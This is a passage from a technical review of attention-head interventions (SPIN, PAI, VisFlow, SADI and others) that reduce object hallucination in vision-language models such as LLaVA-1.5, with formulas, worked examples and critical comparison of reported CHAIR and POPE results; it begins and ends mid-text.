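Here $v$ is the image, $x$ the request, $y_{<t}$ the text written before word $y_t$, and $m$ the number of hallucinated words. A high score means the component made the errors more likely. By this measure, the attention blocks mattered about 3.5 times as much as the MLPs, although the MLPs have twice as many parameters.

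For single heads the score has a flaw. Removing a head that the model needs for naming anything at all will also make hallucinated names less likely. Yang and colleagues therefore subtract the same quantity computed over the real objects:

$$I_h^{\text{contrast}} = I_h^{\text{hallucinated}} - I_h^{\text{real}}$$

Suppose removing head A lowers the probability of an invented "fork" from 40% to 30% and that of a real "plate" from 80% to 78%. Removing head B instead lowers "fork" to 25% and "plate" to 62%. Head B has the higher plain score (0.15 against 0.10) but the lower contrastive score (−0.03 against 0.08). Weakening head B would remove more real objects than invented ones.

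The subtraction made the edit much more effective. When Yang and colleagues applied the same edit to the top 20 heads under each score, sentence-level CHAIR fell from 51.8% to 41.8% with the plain score and to 29.6% with the contrastive one.

The ranking is fairly stable. Scores from 500 images had a rank correlation of 0.93 with scores from 1,000, and replacing a head's output with its average instead of zero gave nearly the same order (0.96). But the scores on the paper's map of all 1,024 heads run only from about −0.01 to 0.01, so even a top-ranked head shifts the balance by roughly one percentage point. Useful edits have to change many heads together, and scores measured one head at a time may miss heads that can substitute for each other.

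Ablation also takes a lot of compute. If each removal takes one pass through the model per caption, scoring 1,024 heads on 1,500 captions takes about 1.5 million passes. But a developer needs to do this only once per model.

### Scoring a head by removing the image

A cheaper test removes the image and leaves every head in place. The model processes the same text with and without the picture, and the score is the distance between a head's two outputs:

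$$D^h_t = \big\| r^h_t(\text{image and text}) - r^h_t(\text{text only}) \big\|$$

This measure, vision-aware head divergence, takes two passes for all heads together. The matching edit, vision-aware head reinforcement (VHR), strengthens the heads that respond most to the image and adds very little time. *CausalLens* (2026) likewise uses a sensitivity measure to guide an intervention on several heads.

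Divergence can find heads that attention statistics miss. By the middle layers, earlier heads have already copied information from the image into the residual streams of the text tokens. Even a head that attends only to those text tokens therefore produces a different output when the image is removed.

However, a large divergence does not show that the head carries correct information. A head that encodes a shadow as a handbag also depends on the image. Removing 576 image tokens also makes softmax redistribute their attention weights over the text, which changes a head's output even if the image part contained nothing useful.

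### Scoring a head by its attention to the image

The cheapest score needs no extra pass, because the model computes it anyway. It is the share of a head's attention that goes to image tokens:

$$S^h_t = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{image}} A^h_{tj}$$

*Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA* (Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi, 2026) ranks heads by how much the share of their attention on the image drops at hallucinated object words relative to real ones.

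Methods differ in which tokens they count as text. For example, a head might give 80% of its attention to the system prompt, 15% to the image and 5% to the conversation. Yang and colleagues leave out the system prompt when they compare text with image, so by their measure this head gives the image three times as much attention as text. A method that counts every token outside the image as text would class it as a text head, with 85% of its attention on text.

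Average attention to the image also depends on which words are included. Sarkar, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models through Image-Guided Head Suppression*, found that from layer 3 onwards, caption words give less than 10% of their attention to the image, although image tokens make up about 76% to 92% of the input. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) reports that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, attention to the image becomes dominant in layers 20 to 27. These findings are compatible because Sarkar and colleagues averaged over every word of the caption, and *Same Attention, Different Truths* found that words that don't name objects give almost no attention to the image after the first layer or two. An average over all words is therefore a poor guide to how much the model attends to the image when it writes "fork".

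### Heads that show an error and heads that cause it

The hallucination heads that Yang and colleagues identified by ablation have a typical attention pattern, giving text 4.75 times as much attention as the image, compared with 1.35 times for the heads at the other end of the ranking. This pattern seems to come from the language model on which LLaVA is built. The top hallucination head's attention pattern over text had a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 would mean identical) with that of the same head in Vicuna-7B, the original text-only model. For the top head at the other end of the ranking, the similarity was 0.63. When Yang and colleagues repeated LLaVA's training on images, the attention patterns of the top hallucination heads also changed more slowly than those of the other heads.

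Yang and colleagues warn against skipping the ablation and picking the heads that attend most to text, because some harmless heads also attend heavily to text, as hallucination heads do. Head 4 in layer 31, for example, attends heavily to text but has no effect on hallucination. Yang and colleagues suggest that such heads keep the text fluent.

Tang, Zhuang and colleagues, in *Not All Tokens and Heads Are Equally Important*, ran a test that bears this out. They sorted LLaVA-1.5's heads by the kind of token that gets most of their attention, zeroed the top four of each kind, and scored the captions:

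| Heads zeroed | CHAIR, sentence level | CHAIR, instance level | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0% | 6.8% | 59.1% |
| Image heads | 46.0% | 22.1% | 56.4% |
| System-prompt heads | 20.0% | 6.7% | 58.0% |
| Text heads | 19.0% | 7.2% | 58.4% |
| Text heads in shallow layers | 15.0% | 5.7% | 57.4% |
| Random heads | 20.0% | 7.4% | 56.0% |

Removing four of the heads that attend most to the image more than doubled the hallucination rate, which shows that the model relies heavily on them. Attention to text was a poor guide to which heads do harm, because removing the heads that attend most to text had about the same effect as removing random ones, unless the choice was restricted to the first layers.

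Any edit to a model can change its captions, for instance by making them shorter, so the row for random heads in this table is needed to show how much of the change comes from the choice of heads. Sandhu and colleagues used a stricter control. They first screened candidate heads by ablation, including some that the attention ranking had not selected, and kept 32. They then trained a small add-on that could change only those heads, and an identical one for 32 random heads with the same number in each layer. On 200 images, the add-on for random heads left sentence-level CHAIR at 40%, while the one for the selected heads lowered it to 10%.

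So the selected heads did have special influence over the captions, though perhaps over their length rather than accuracy itself. In the training examples, short human-written captions were rated above the model's own, and in the main experiment the add-on cut average caption length from 61 words to 28.

Heads that only reveal an error can still be useful as a gauge. Sandhu and colleagues average the image share of their 32 heads at each step, $g_t$, and lower the scores of all object words when it falls below a threshold $\theta$:

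$$\ell_v \leftarrow \ell_v + \lambda \min(0,\; g_t - \theta)$$

With their settings ($\theta = 0.08$, $\lambda = 10$), an image share of 5% lowers the score of "fork" by 0.3, which cuts its odds relative to unpenalized words by about a quarter. Even if the heads put no attention on the image, the odds would fall by only a little over half. On 400 COCO images, this mild penalty alone reduced sentence-level CHAIR from 37% to 31% without shortening the captions. The instance-level score fell from 15.6% to 14.1%, which could be chance ($p = 0.21$).

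### Suppressing heads that neglect the image

Sarkar and colleagues' method, called SPIN, turns the attention score directly into an edit. For each new token and in each layer, it ranks the heads by their attention to the image. The top $k$ stay as they are and the rest get a small multiplier:

$$g^h = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } h \text{ is among the top } k \text{ by } \sum_{j\in\text{image}} q^h\cdot k^h_j \\ \beta & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

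SPIN ranks the heads again at every token, so it doesn't need to search for a fixed set of bad heads. The published formula sums attention logits rather than softmax weights, so its ranking can differ from one based on the heads' actual attention to the image.

Sarkar and colleagues weakened 5% of the heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B, or one or two of the 32 in each layer. With $\beta = 0.08$, sentence-level CHAIR on 500 COCO images fell from 44.4% to 26.4% and instance-level CHAIR from 12.3% to 7.6%, while F1 barely changed (77.8% to 77.6%). A stronger version with $\beta = 0.01$ reduced CHAIR to 16.6% and 5.6%, but also lowered F1 by three points. On POPE, with the earlier questions and answers kept in the context, accuracy rose from 85.7% to 88.2%. The edited model ran almost as fast as the unedited one, and up to 1.8 times as fast as competing methods.

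Other models needed very different settings, with the best results coming from weakening 30% of heads in Qwen-VL and 45% in Shikra, another open vision-language model. The effect also doesn't grow smoothly with the number of heads. The unedited LLaVA-1.5-13B had a sentence-level CHAIR score of 41.4%. Suppressing 5% of its heads raised the score to 45.8%, suppressing 10% lowered it to 29.6%, and suppressing 15% brought it back to 41.6%. With 500 captions, chance alone would rarely produce swings that large. The method seems to depend on whether a few particular heads fall within the cut-off.

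In LLaVA-1.5-7B, nearly the whole gain depends on a handful of heads in layers 1 to 3. Editing all 32 layers gave a sentence-level CHAIR of 17.4%, and editing only the first 16 gave 18.2%. Editing every layer except the first three gave 42.0%, almost as high as with no edit at all. Sarkar and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the model's harmful heads are spread over all layers. Qwen-VL, by contrast, kept about two-thirds of its gain when the first seven layers were left unedited.

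SPIN performed worse in an outside test than in Sarkar and colleagues' own tests. Sandhu and colleagues ran it on LLaVA-1.5-7B with three limits on caption length. Sentence-level CHAIR went from 28.0% to 30.3% with a limit of 64 tokens, from 36.5% to 36.8% with 80, and from 51.3% to 47.5% with 128. They caution that the comparison is specific to their protocol, and their prompt and images differed from those of Sarkar and colleagues. Still, Sarkar and colleagues reported a drop of 18 points in a similar setting, while the largest drop here was under 4, which suggests that the published gain depends on details of the set-up. One such detail is how the model picks its words. In Sarkar and colleagues' tests, SPIN slightly lowered POPE accuracy (83.0% to 82.5%) when the model sampled its words at random instead of always taking the most likely one.

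### Switching off text attention in selected heads

SPIN weakens a head's whole output, including the information it takes from the image. Yang and colleagues remove only the part that comes from text, and only in the heads with the highest contrastive scores. Setting that part to zero at every step reduced hallucination but also lowered BLEU, which measures how closely the wording matches human captions. Their final method therefore checks 20 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B at each token and sets a head's attention weights on text to zero only if the head gives more than 40% of its attention to text.

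With captions of up to 128 tokens, sentence-level CHAIR fell from 51.8% to 29.6%, while BLEU barely changed (17.9 to 17.8). The heads chosen on COCO also worked on Nocaps, a set of images with objects that COCO lacks, where the CHAIR score fell from 43.2% to 35.6%. Three human raters scored the edited descriptions higher for avoiding hallucination (3.87 against 3.25 out of 5) and slightly lower for quality (3.85 against 3.99).

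The edited model took about as long per caption as the unedited one. However, the method needs the attention weights, and FlashAttention, the fastest standard software for attention, saves memory by never storing them. Yang and colleagues therefore developed a second version, which retrains the hallucination heads to rely less on text and then needs no edit while the model runs.

The benefits shrink in larger models:

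| Model | CHAIR, sentence level | CHAIR, instance level |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 51.8% → 29.6% | 13.3% → 8.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 48.6% → 38.8% | 12.4% → 9.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 28.4% → 22.6% | 7.4% → 4.9% |
| Chameleon-30B | 38.0% → 34.8% | 12.6% → 12.5% |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 23.2% → 20.4% | 6.4% → 5.6% |

Yang and colleagues also counted the heads whose contrastive score was more than a quarter of the highest in the same model. They found 42 in the 7B LLaVA (4.1% of its heads), 37 in the 13B and 10 in the 34B (0.3%). These models differ in training data and image resolution as well as size, so size may not explain the drop. But given these figures, results from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the standard test model in this field, may not carry over to the much stronger models of 2026.

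### Editing tokens and heads together

Tang and colleagues' VisFlow edits attention heads and selects among image tokens. For the head edits, it identifies two kinds of heads while the model processes the prompt, then reuses that result for the rest of the answer. If a head's attention to the system prompt exceeds a threshold, VisFlow cuts that attention by 60% in LLaVA-1.5. If a head in layers 0 to 7 attends too much to the text, VisFlow removes its attention to text entirely.

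For the token-level part, VisFlow scores each image token by the attention it receives from the other image tokens, averaged over the $H$ heads of a layer:

$$R(j) = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\ \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{image},\; i\neq j} A^h_{ij}$$

Tokens that score more than half of the highest score count as sinks, which attract attention without representing anything meaningful in the picture. Tokens above one-twentieth of the highest score count as salient. In captioning, VisFlow multiplies the attention that text tokens give to salient tokens by 10 and the attention they give to sinks by 0.4, then rescales all weights to sum to one. For POPE's yes/no questions, both multipliers are 20. Tang and colleagues say that sinks may hold a summary of the whole scene, which would explain why attention to them should be reduced in captioning but increased for POPE.

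In LLaVA-1.5, VisFlow reduced instance-level CHAIR from 6.8% to 3.8% and raised recall from 59.1% to 63.1%, so the gain did not come from mentioning fewer objects. In MiniGPT-4 and mPLUG-Owl2, which use fewer tokens per image, VisFlow used only its head-level part. Sentence-level CHAIR fell by 7 points in each model and recall by 1.4 points. On POPE's adversarial questions, LLaVA-1.5's F1 rose from 73.5% to 84.4%.

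The table compares the three methods on captions by LLaVA-1.5:

| Method | CHAIR, sentence level | CHAIR, instance level | Check on content or wording | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN (Sarkar and colleagues) | 44.4% → 26.4% | 12.3% → 7.6% | F1 77.8% → 77.6% | close to unedited |
| Text attention off in 20 heads (Yang and colleagues) | 51.8% → 29.6% | 13.3% → 8.0% | BLEU 17.9 → 17.8 | similar to unedited |
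| VisFlow (Tang and colleagues) | 20.0% → 15.0% | 6.8% → 3.8% | recall 59.1% → 63.1% | similar to beam search |

Beam search, which tracks several candidate sentences at once, is significantly slower than ordinary decoding. The unedited models' scores differ so much mainly because of caption length. Tang and colleagues limited captions to 64 tokens and Yang and colleagues to 128. In Sandhu and colleagues' tests, raising the limit from 64 to 128 tokens raised the unedited model's score from 28.0% to 51.3%. VisFlow's sentence-level scores are all whole percentages, which would fit a test of only 100 captions. If so, its drop from 20% to 15% is a difference of five captions.

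### Strengthening perception and reasoning heads

Unlike the edits so far, which treat attention to text as a problem, *Mitigating Hallucination in Multimodal Reasoning via Functional Attention Control* (2025) strengthens some of the heads that attend most to text. It deals with models that write out their reasoning before they answer. These models can miss evidence in the image, or they can read the image correctly and then lose track of their own intermediate steps. The paper argues that in the second case, attention in the deeper layers drifts back to the image when it should stay on the reasoning.

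The method averages each head's image share $S^h$ over all tokens and sorts heads by share and depth:

$$g^h = \begin{cases} 1.16 & \text{layer} \le 7 \text{ and } S^h \ge 0.22 \quad \text{(perception)}\\ 1.30 & \text{layer} \ge 3 \text{ and } S^h \le 0.01 \quad \text{(reasoning)}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

These are the values for Ocean-R1, one of the three models tested. The "reasoning" label is loose. With the boundary at layer 3, it covers any head in nearly all of the model's layers that gives at least 99% of its attention to tokens outside the image, including the system prompt.

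The edit raised accuracy by an average of 4.8 points across three models and six benchmarks. The largest gain was 14.8 points, for R1-Onevision on CLEVR, a set of questions about scenes of simple coloured shapes. On HallusionBench, which tests for visual illusions and answers driven by language habits, the gains were 2.5 to 4.2 points. A run of 200 HallusionBench questions took about 103 seconds with the edit and 101 without it, while the comparison methods took 1.2 to 6.6 times as long as the unedited model.

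The two groups of heads interact. In R1-Onevision, strengthening only the reasoning heads lowered accuracy on MathVision, a set of visual mathematics problems, from 33.5% to 29.6%, and strengthening only the perception heads barely changed it, at 33.9%. Strengthening both raised it to 39.1%. The separate effects don't predict this gain, so testing each group on its own is not enough.

Part of the average gain may come from tuning. The researchers tried more than 150 combinations of layer boundaries and chose one by comparing results on CLEVR, SEED-Bench and MathVision. These three are also among the six benchmarks in the final evaluation. Based on MathVision alone, they would have chosen a later boundary for the reasoning heads, around layer 10.

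### Less text or more image

Yang and colleagues also tried the opposite of their own edit, multiplying the attention that hallucination heads give to image tokens by up to 3.5. The hallucination rate did not fall, and the same change in random heads had no effect either. Yet other researchers have reduced errors by raising attention to the image, also in LLaVA-1.5, so a difference between models cannot explain the conflicting results.

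Some of the contrary evidence is ambiguous. Liu, Zheng and Chen's PAI, the best-known method of this kind, raises the attention logits of image tokens. In Sarkar and colleagues' comparison, it lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's sentence-level CHAIR from 44.4% to 27.2%. But PAI also subtracts the word scores that the model would give without the image, and this second step may account for much of the gain. When Tang and colleagues tested PAI's attention step alone on POPE, F1 still rose by more than 4 points for all three kinds of absent objects. When they tested the token-level part of VisFlow alone on captions, instance-level CHAIR fell from 6.8% to 5.3% with almost the same recall. Raising attention to the image can therefore help with captions as well as yes/no questions.

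The likeliest reason for the disagreement is that these edits are different operations under the same name. Yang and colleagues multiply attention weights after softmax and describe no rescaling afterwards. The image part of the output grows while the text part stays exactly as it was. PAI changes the logits before softmax and VisFlow rescales the weights afterwards, so in both, the image gains attention at the expense of everything else. If a head gives image tokens a combined share $b$ and an edit multiplies their weights by $c$, rescaling shrinks the text part to

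$$r^h_{\text{text}} \rightarrow \frac{r^h_{\text{text}}}{1 + (c-1)\,b}$$

For a head with $b = 40\%$ and $c = 3.5$, this halves the text part. Methods that "raise attention to the image" thus also weaken the influence of the text, which Yang and colleagues found effective.

Their negative result fits this account. Hallucination heads start with 4.75 times as much attention on text as on the image. Multiplying the image side by 3.5 lowers this ratio to about 1.36, almost the same as in the harmless heads, but it didn't help. This suggests that the text part, rather than a lack of image information, causes the hallucinations, and that adding image information doesn't cancel its effect.

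Yang and colleagues offer a geometric version of this explanation. They argue that the text tokens' vectors contain directions that no combination of image tokens can reproduce, so changing the weights on the image cannot remove what the text contributes. The argument is plausible, but their measurement does not establish it. The formula they print gives the size of the part of the text vectors that the image tokens can reproduce, but the argument depends on the size of the remainder.

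The choice of heads probably matters too. Yang and colleagues raised image attention in a small set of heads that hardly use the image. Even with rescaling, the edit would do little in those heads, because by the formula above the text part shrinks by only a fifth when $b = 10\%$ and $c = 3.5$. VisFlow's token-level part applies to every head from layer 2 onwards, including the image heads whose removal more than doubled hallucination.

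The findings on depth are harder to reconcile. Yang and colleagues locate hallucination heads in the middle and deep layers, whereas SPIN's gains in LLaVA-1.5-7B come almost entirely from the first three layers, and Tang and colleagues found that zeroing text heads helped only in shallow ones. The contrastive score may hide the early heads, because their output affects every later layer and probably every object word, real or invented, so the subtraction cancels most of their effect. If so, editing an early head could reduce hallucination even if the head doesn't rank high as a cause of it, but its broad influence would also make the edit risky.

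The amount of attention a model pays to an image is not a reliable sign that its description is true. *Same Attention, Different Truths* compared real and hallucinated objects in LLaVA-1.5-7B's descriptions of 500 COCO images. In layers 20 to 27, where attention to the image is strongest, the model paid comparable attention to the image for both. In one example, its attention settled on specific regions of the picture both for a real chair and for a bowl that was not there. The model was already attending to the image when it hallucinated the bowl, and multiplying its attention to that region could make the bowl more likely.

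## Combining many heads into one map of the image

Some methods first compare all the heads in a layer to avoid strengthening one that attends to the wrong part of the image. They combine the heads' scores into a consensus map and use it to set how much to raise each image token's logit.

Three successive methods change the last token's logits for image tokens. PAI raises these logits in each head without using the other heads. *Devils in Middle Layers* adds the average of all heads' scores to every head. SADI replaces the average with a median and directs the correction at heads that deviate from it. Below, $e^h_j$ is head $h$'s logit for image token $j$, and $H$ is the number of heads in the layer.

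### PAI: each head amplifies its own scores

PAI's edit uses only the head's own logit:

$$e^h_j \leftarrow e^h_j + \alpha\,|e^h_j|$$

Liu and colleagues argue that the scores already point towards relevant image content, because developers have trained these models to connect images with text. They also see no need to select heads, since a head with weak scores on the image gets a smaller push.

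Because of the absolute value, the edit never lowers a logit. But with $\alpha$ below 1, it also preserves each head's ranking of the patches. It widens the gaps between positive logits and narrows those between negative ones. If a head gives its highest positive logit to an irrelevant patch, PAI makes that patch stand out more.

Liu and colleagues used an $\alpha$ of 0.5 for LLaVA-1.5, 0.6 for Shikra and 0.2 for MiniGPT-4, which has far fewer image tokens. PAI skips the shallow layers and starts where the token that opens the sequence begins to absorb a large share of attention. Its subtraction step, which needs a second run without the image, changes the next-word probabilities to

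$$p = \gamma\, p_{\text{with image}} - (\gamma - 1)\, p_{\text{without image}}, \qquad \gamma = 1.1$$

If "fork" has a probability of 40% with the image and 60% without it, the adjusted value is 38%.

With greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely next word, PAI lowered sentence-level CHAIR on 500 COCO images from 46.6% to 24.8% for LLaVA, from 51.2% to 37.6% for Shikra and from 32.8% to 26.3% for MiniGPT-4. When LLaVA sampled its words instead, the score fell less, from 58.2% to 43.4%. *When Attention Dynamics Matter* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports an even smaller drop under sampling, from 55.1% to 53.1%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the edit makes invented words less likely but leaves them among the candidates, so sampling can still pick them.

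### Adding the average of all heads

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Devils in Middle Layers of Large Vision-Language Models*, started from a difference they saw in LLaVA-1.5-7B's attention maps. When the model correctly wrote "bus", the heads they examined attended to different details, all within the area of the bus. When it invented "people" in the same description, the heads attended to several unrelated objects. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the model mixes information from these objects and names something that is not there. The evidence for this is a set of example images, which doesn't establish how often the pattern occurs.

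Their remedy is to give every head the average strength of all heads' scores:

$$e^h_j \leftarrow e^h_j + \alpha\,\frac{1}{H}\sum_{k=1}^{H} |e^k_j|$$

A patch gets a large increase in all the heads if many of them score it highly, and a small one if only one does.

To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies the model's final word-prediction step to an intermediate activation. For LLaVA's image tokens, the resulting words were unrelated to the image patches in layers 5 to 18 but matched them in layers 19 to 26. Object words attended strongly to the image in both ranges. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the model gathers visual information in the earlier range and interprets it in the later one, and edited only the earlier range.

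For the same $\alpha$, the mean method and PAI add the same total amount to a patch across the heads of a layer, $\alpha \sum_h |e^h_j|$. PAI adds most of it to the heads that already have large scores, while the mean method divides it equally among the heads.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether that division matters by running PAI's attention edit, without the subtraction step, in the same layers as their own. The scores are sentence-level CHAIR:

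| Model | Unedited | PAI, attention edit only | Mean of all heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.0% | 26.6% | 25.0% |
| Shikra-7B | 57.6% | 45.8% | 23.8% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 31.8% | 30.2% | 21.4% |

On LLaVA, combining the heads made almost no difference to this score, with a gap of eight captions out of 500, although instance-level CHAIR also fell from 8.1% to 6.7%. On Shikra, the gap is far too large to be chance. The MiniGPT-4 result is harder to interpret because PAI's default strength for that model is 0.2, while the mean method used 0.5. If Jiang and colleagues kept PAI's default, the mean method may have scored better because its intervention was stronger.

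The same figures show that PAI's success on LLaVA comes mostly from its attention edit. The complete method reached 24.2% in these tests, so the subtraction step contributed little. On MiniGPT-4 the complete method reached 23.2%, and most of the gain disappeared without the subtraction step, though the two versions may also have edited different layers.

Both methods are very sensitive to the strength $\alpha$. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.5 in the mean method cut LLaVA's sentence-level CHAIR from 41.6% to 25.0%. At 0.6, CHAIR was 1.0%, but F1 had fallen from 76.1% to 49.3%. With PAI, CHAIR was 42.4%, 24.6% and 7.8% at the same three strengths, and F1 was down to 62.6% at 0.6. A comparison between two such methods therefore depends heavily on the strengths chosen.

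### The median and the soft mask in SADI

Xu and colleagues object to two features of the mean method. A few heads with extreme scores can distort an average, and adding the same map to every head also changes heads that were working well. SADI computes a different correction for each head and image token. It starts from the absolute logits $a^h_j = |e^h_j|$ and proceeds as follows:

1. The consensus is the median across heads, computed separately for each image token: $C_j = \text{median}_h\, a^h_j$.
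2. The disagreement $S_j$ is the standard deviation of the same scores across heads:

$$S_j = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H-1}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(a^h_j - \bar a_j\big)^2}$$

3. The strength rises with disagreement, from $\alpha_{\min}$ at the token where the heads differ least to $\alpha_{\max}$ where they differ most:

$$\alpha_j = \alpha_{\min} + (\alpha_{\max} - \alpha_{\min})\,\frac{S_j - S_{\min}}{S_{\max} - S_{\min}}$$

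4. A mask between 0 and 1 measures how far a head is from the consensus, relative to the disagreement: $M^h_j = \text{clamp}\big(|a^h_j - C_j| / S_j,\; 0,\; 1\big)$. It reaches 1 when the head is one standard deviation away or more.
5. The edit adds the product of strength, consensus and mask to the original logit:

$$e^h_j \leftarrow e^h_j + \alpha_j\, C_j\, M^h_j$$

The published formulas also add a tiny constant to the denominators to avoid division by zero. Xu and colleagues recommend about 0.25 for $\alpha_{\min}$ and 0.80 for $\alpha_{\max}$. They found that stronger settings reduce hallucination further but make descriptions poorer.

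The correction is always an addition, even if the head's score is already above the consensus. Xu and colleagues also tried subtracting from suspicious background areas, which brought back many of the hallucinations.

### A worked example with five heads

In this example, an image has three patches: a dog, empty background and a small ball. A layer has five heads, three of which give the patches logits of (4, 1, 1) and so attend mainly to the dog. One gives (1, 4, 1) and attends mainly to the background, and one gives (1, 1, 4) and attends mainly to the ball.

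For the dog patch, the five scores are 4, 4, 4, 1 and 1, so the median is 4. For each of the other patches, four scores are 1 and one is 4, so the median is 1. The consensus is therefore (4, 1, 1). The three dog heads have exactly these scores, so their masks are zero and SADI leaves them unchanged.

The standard deviations are 1.64 for the dog and 1.34 for the other two patches, so the strength is 0.8 for the dog and 0.25 for the others. The background head deviates from the consensus by 3 on both the dog and the background. Both deviations exceed one standard deviation, so both masks are 1. Its new logits are:

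- dog: $1 + 0.8 \times 4 \times 1 = 4.2$
- background: $4 + 0.25 \times 1 \times 1 = 4.25$
- ball: $1 + 0.25 \times 1 \times 0 = 1$

Of this head's attention to the three patches, the background's share falls from 91% to 50%, and the dog's rises from 5% to 48%. This is the intended correction if the background head would otherwise have contributed to an invented object.

The same calculation changes the ball head's logits to (4.2, 1, 4.25) and reduces the ball's share from 91% to 50%. But this head was correct, and it was the only one attending to the ball. The formulas cannot distinguish an error from a correct signal that most heads lack, because both appear only as distance from the median.

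The three methods treat these heads very differently. The percentages are shares among the three patches, with $\alpha = 0.5$ for PAI and the mean method:

| Edit | Dog heads: share on dog | Background head: share on background | Ball head: share on ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| PAI | 98% | 98% | 98% |
| Mean of all heads | 95% | 88% | 88% |
| SADI | 91% | 50% | 50% |

PAI strengthens every head's existing attention pattern, including the background head's. The average of the absolute logits is (2.8, 1.6, 1.6), so the mean method adds 1.4 to the dog and 0.8 to each of the other patches in every head. This barely reduces the background head's error, but it also leaves the ball head nearly intact. SADI corrects the error much more strongly, but it weakens attention to the ball equally.

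That force comes partly from the varying strength and partly from the median. If SADI used the average instead of the median and changed nothing else, the background head's share on the background would be 74%, and the ball head's share on the ball would again be the same.

All three edits also take attention away from text. Suppose image tokens held 20% of each head's attention before the edit and the text logits stay the same. PAI raises the image share to 63% in all five heads. The mean method raises it to 49% in the dog heads and 37% in the other two. SADI leaves the dog heads at 20% and raises the other two to 37%. In this example, SADI changes the balance between image and text least because it leaves most of the heads unchanged.

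The majority of heads can also be wrong. If three heads attend to the background and two to the dog, the consensus favours the background, and SADI then lowers the dog's share in the two correct heads from 91% to 64%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, 15 of the 32 heads in a layer could give a small object a high score without raising its median score.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and did not test crowded or partly hidden scenes separately. For future work, they propose grouping the heads into clusters to preserve the readings of a minority. That would preserve the ball head's reading, but it would preserve the background head's equally well unless the method had other evidence about which was right.

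### Signs, outliers and small disagreements

In the worked example, all logits are positive and several heads agree exactly. Real logits often meet neither condition, and the formulas then have some less obvious effects.

Because of the absolute value, a strongly negative logit counts as a strong signal. Suppose every head almost ignores one patch, giving it a logit of −6, and gives another patch a logit of 2. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the mean method adds 3 to the ignored patch and only 1 to the other, though the ignored patch still ranks lower (−3 against 3).

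Taking absolute values also makes heads with opposite signs appear to agree. If half the heads score a patch at 3 and the other half at −3, the mean of the absolute values is 3, the same as if all heads scored it at 3. SADI has this problem too, because the absolute scores are identical. It finds no disagreement and makes no correction, although half the heads attend to the patch and half avoid it. Xu and colleagues call the absolute value an empirical choice and say it doesn't imply that signs are irrelevant.

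In practice, SADI raises many image logits in most heads, as the earlier methods do. Each patch has 32 different scores, so few heads will match the median exactly. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average mask is about 0.63, and a third of the heads get the full correction. Some of SADI's benefit may therefore come from this general increase in image logits rather than from correcting unusual heads.

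The mask divides each head's distance from the median by the standard deviation across heads, so very small differences can trigger it. Suppose three heads score a patch at 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1. The standard deviation is 0.1, so the outer two heads are one standard deviation from the median. Even at the minimum strength of 0.25, SADI adds 1 to each of them and nothing to the middle head. The scores become 4.9, 4.0 and 5.1, so the heads differ more than before.

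Unlike the median used for the consensus, the strength formula is sensitive to extreme scores, because it scales every patch between the smallest and largest disagreement in the image. If the example had a fourth patch with a standard deviation of 5, the strength for the dog would fall from 0.8 to 0.30. The background head's share on the background would fall only to 86% among the original three patches, instead of to 50%. A single odd patch could thus remove most of the correction elsewhere. How often this happens depends on the distribution of the heads' scores in real images, which Xu and colleagues do not report.

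### Results on captions and yes/no questions

On LLaVA-1.5-7B, SADI reduced sentence-level CHAIR from 53.0% to 20.4%, compared with 25.0% for the mean method. Instance-level CHAIR fell from 15.6% to 4.9% with SADI and to 6.7% with the mean method. The models used greedy decoding and could write up to 512 tokens. Sentence-level scores for all the models tested were:

| Model | Unedited | PAI | Mean of all heads | SADI |
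|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 53.0% | 24.2% | 25.0% | 20.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 49.8% | 33.0% | 25.8% | 21.2% |
| Shikra-7B | 57.6% | 38.6% | 23.8% | 20.0% |
| MiniGPT-4-7B | 31.8% | 23.2% | 21.4% | 19.2% |

F1 for the smaller LLaVA hardly moved. It was 76.7% without an edit, 76.1% with the mean method and 76.4% with SADI.

The comparison between the mean method and SADI is less reliable than it looks in the table. Every caption score that Xu and colleagues give for an older method in this test matches the earlier paper by Jiang and colleagues to the last digit. They probably took the scores from that paper, since one of the older methods, VCD, adds random noise to the image, and a new run would be unlikely to reproduce its scores exactly. Both groups drew 500 random images from the same COCO set, but they may not have drawn the same images.

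For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the gap between the two methods is 23 captions out of 500. If the methods were tested on separate random samples, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. SADI also scored lower on the other three models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the tests may have used the same images, in which case they aren't independent.

Even if the gain is real, the median may not be the cause. Xu and colleagues never tested SADI with only the median replaced by a mean. Their only comparison is with the complete mean method, which also lacks the varying strength and the mask. The results support the three changes together, but they can't show which of them helps.

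On POPE, SADI raised LLaVA-1.5's average F1 from 79.7% to 86.7%, and the mean method raised it to 86.1%. The size of this gain depends on the baseline. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (Jo, Bae and Kim, 2026) reports scores that average 85.6% for an unedited LLaVA-1.5 with greedy decoding, and PAI left that average unchanged. Differences in prompts or decoding can apparently move the unedited score almost as much as SADI did.

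SADI took about 8% longer than the unedited model. Generating 80 tokens on an Nvidia H800 processor took 1,555 milliseconds with SADI, 1,498 with the mean method and 1,440 without an edit. VCD took about twice as long as the unedited model because it needs a second pass for every token.

### Early, middle and late layers

Both groups tested their edits in different parts of LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Layers edited | Mean method: CHAIR, sentence level | Mean method: F1 | SADI: CHAIR, sentence level | SADI: F1 |
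|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0% | 76.7% | 53.0% | 76.7% |
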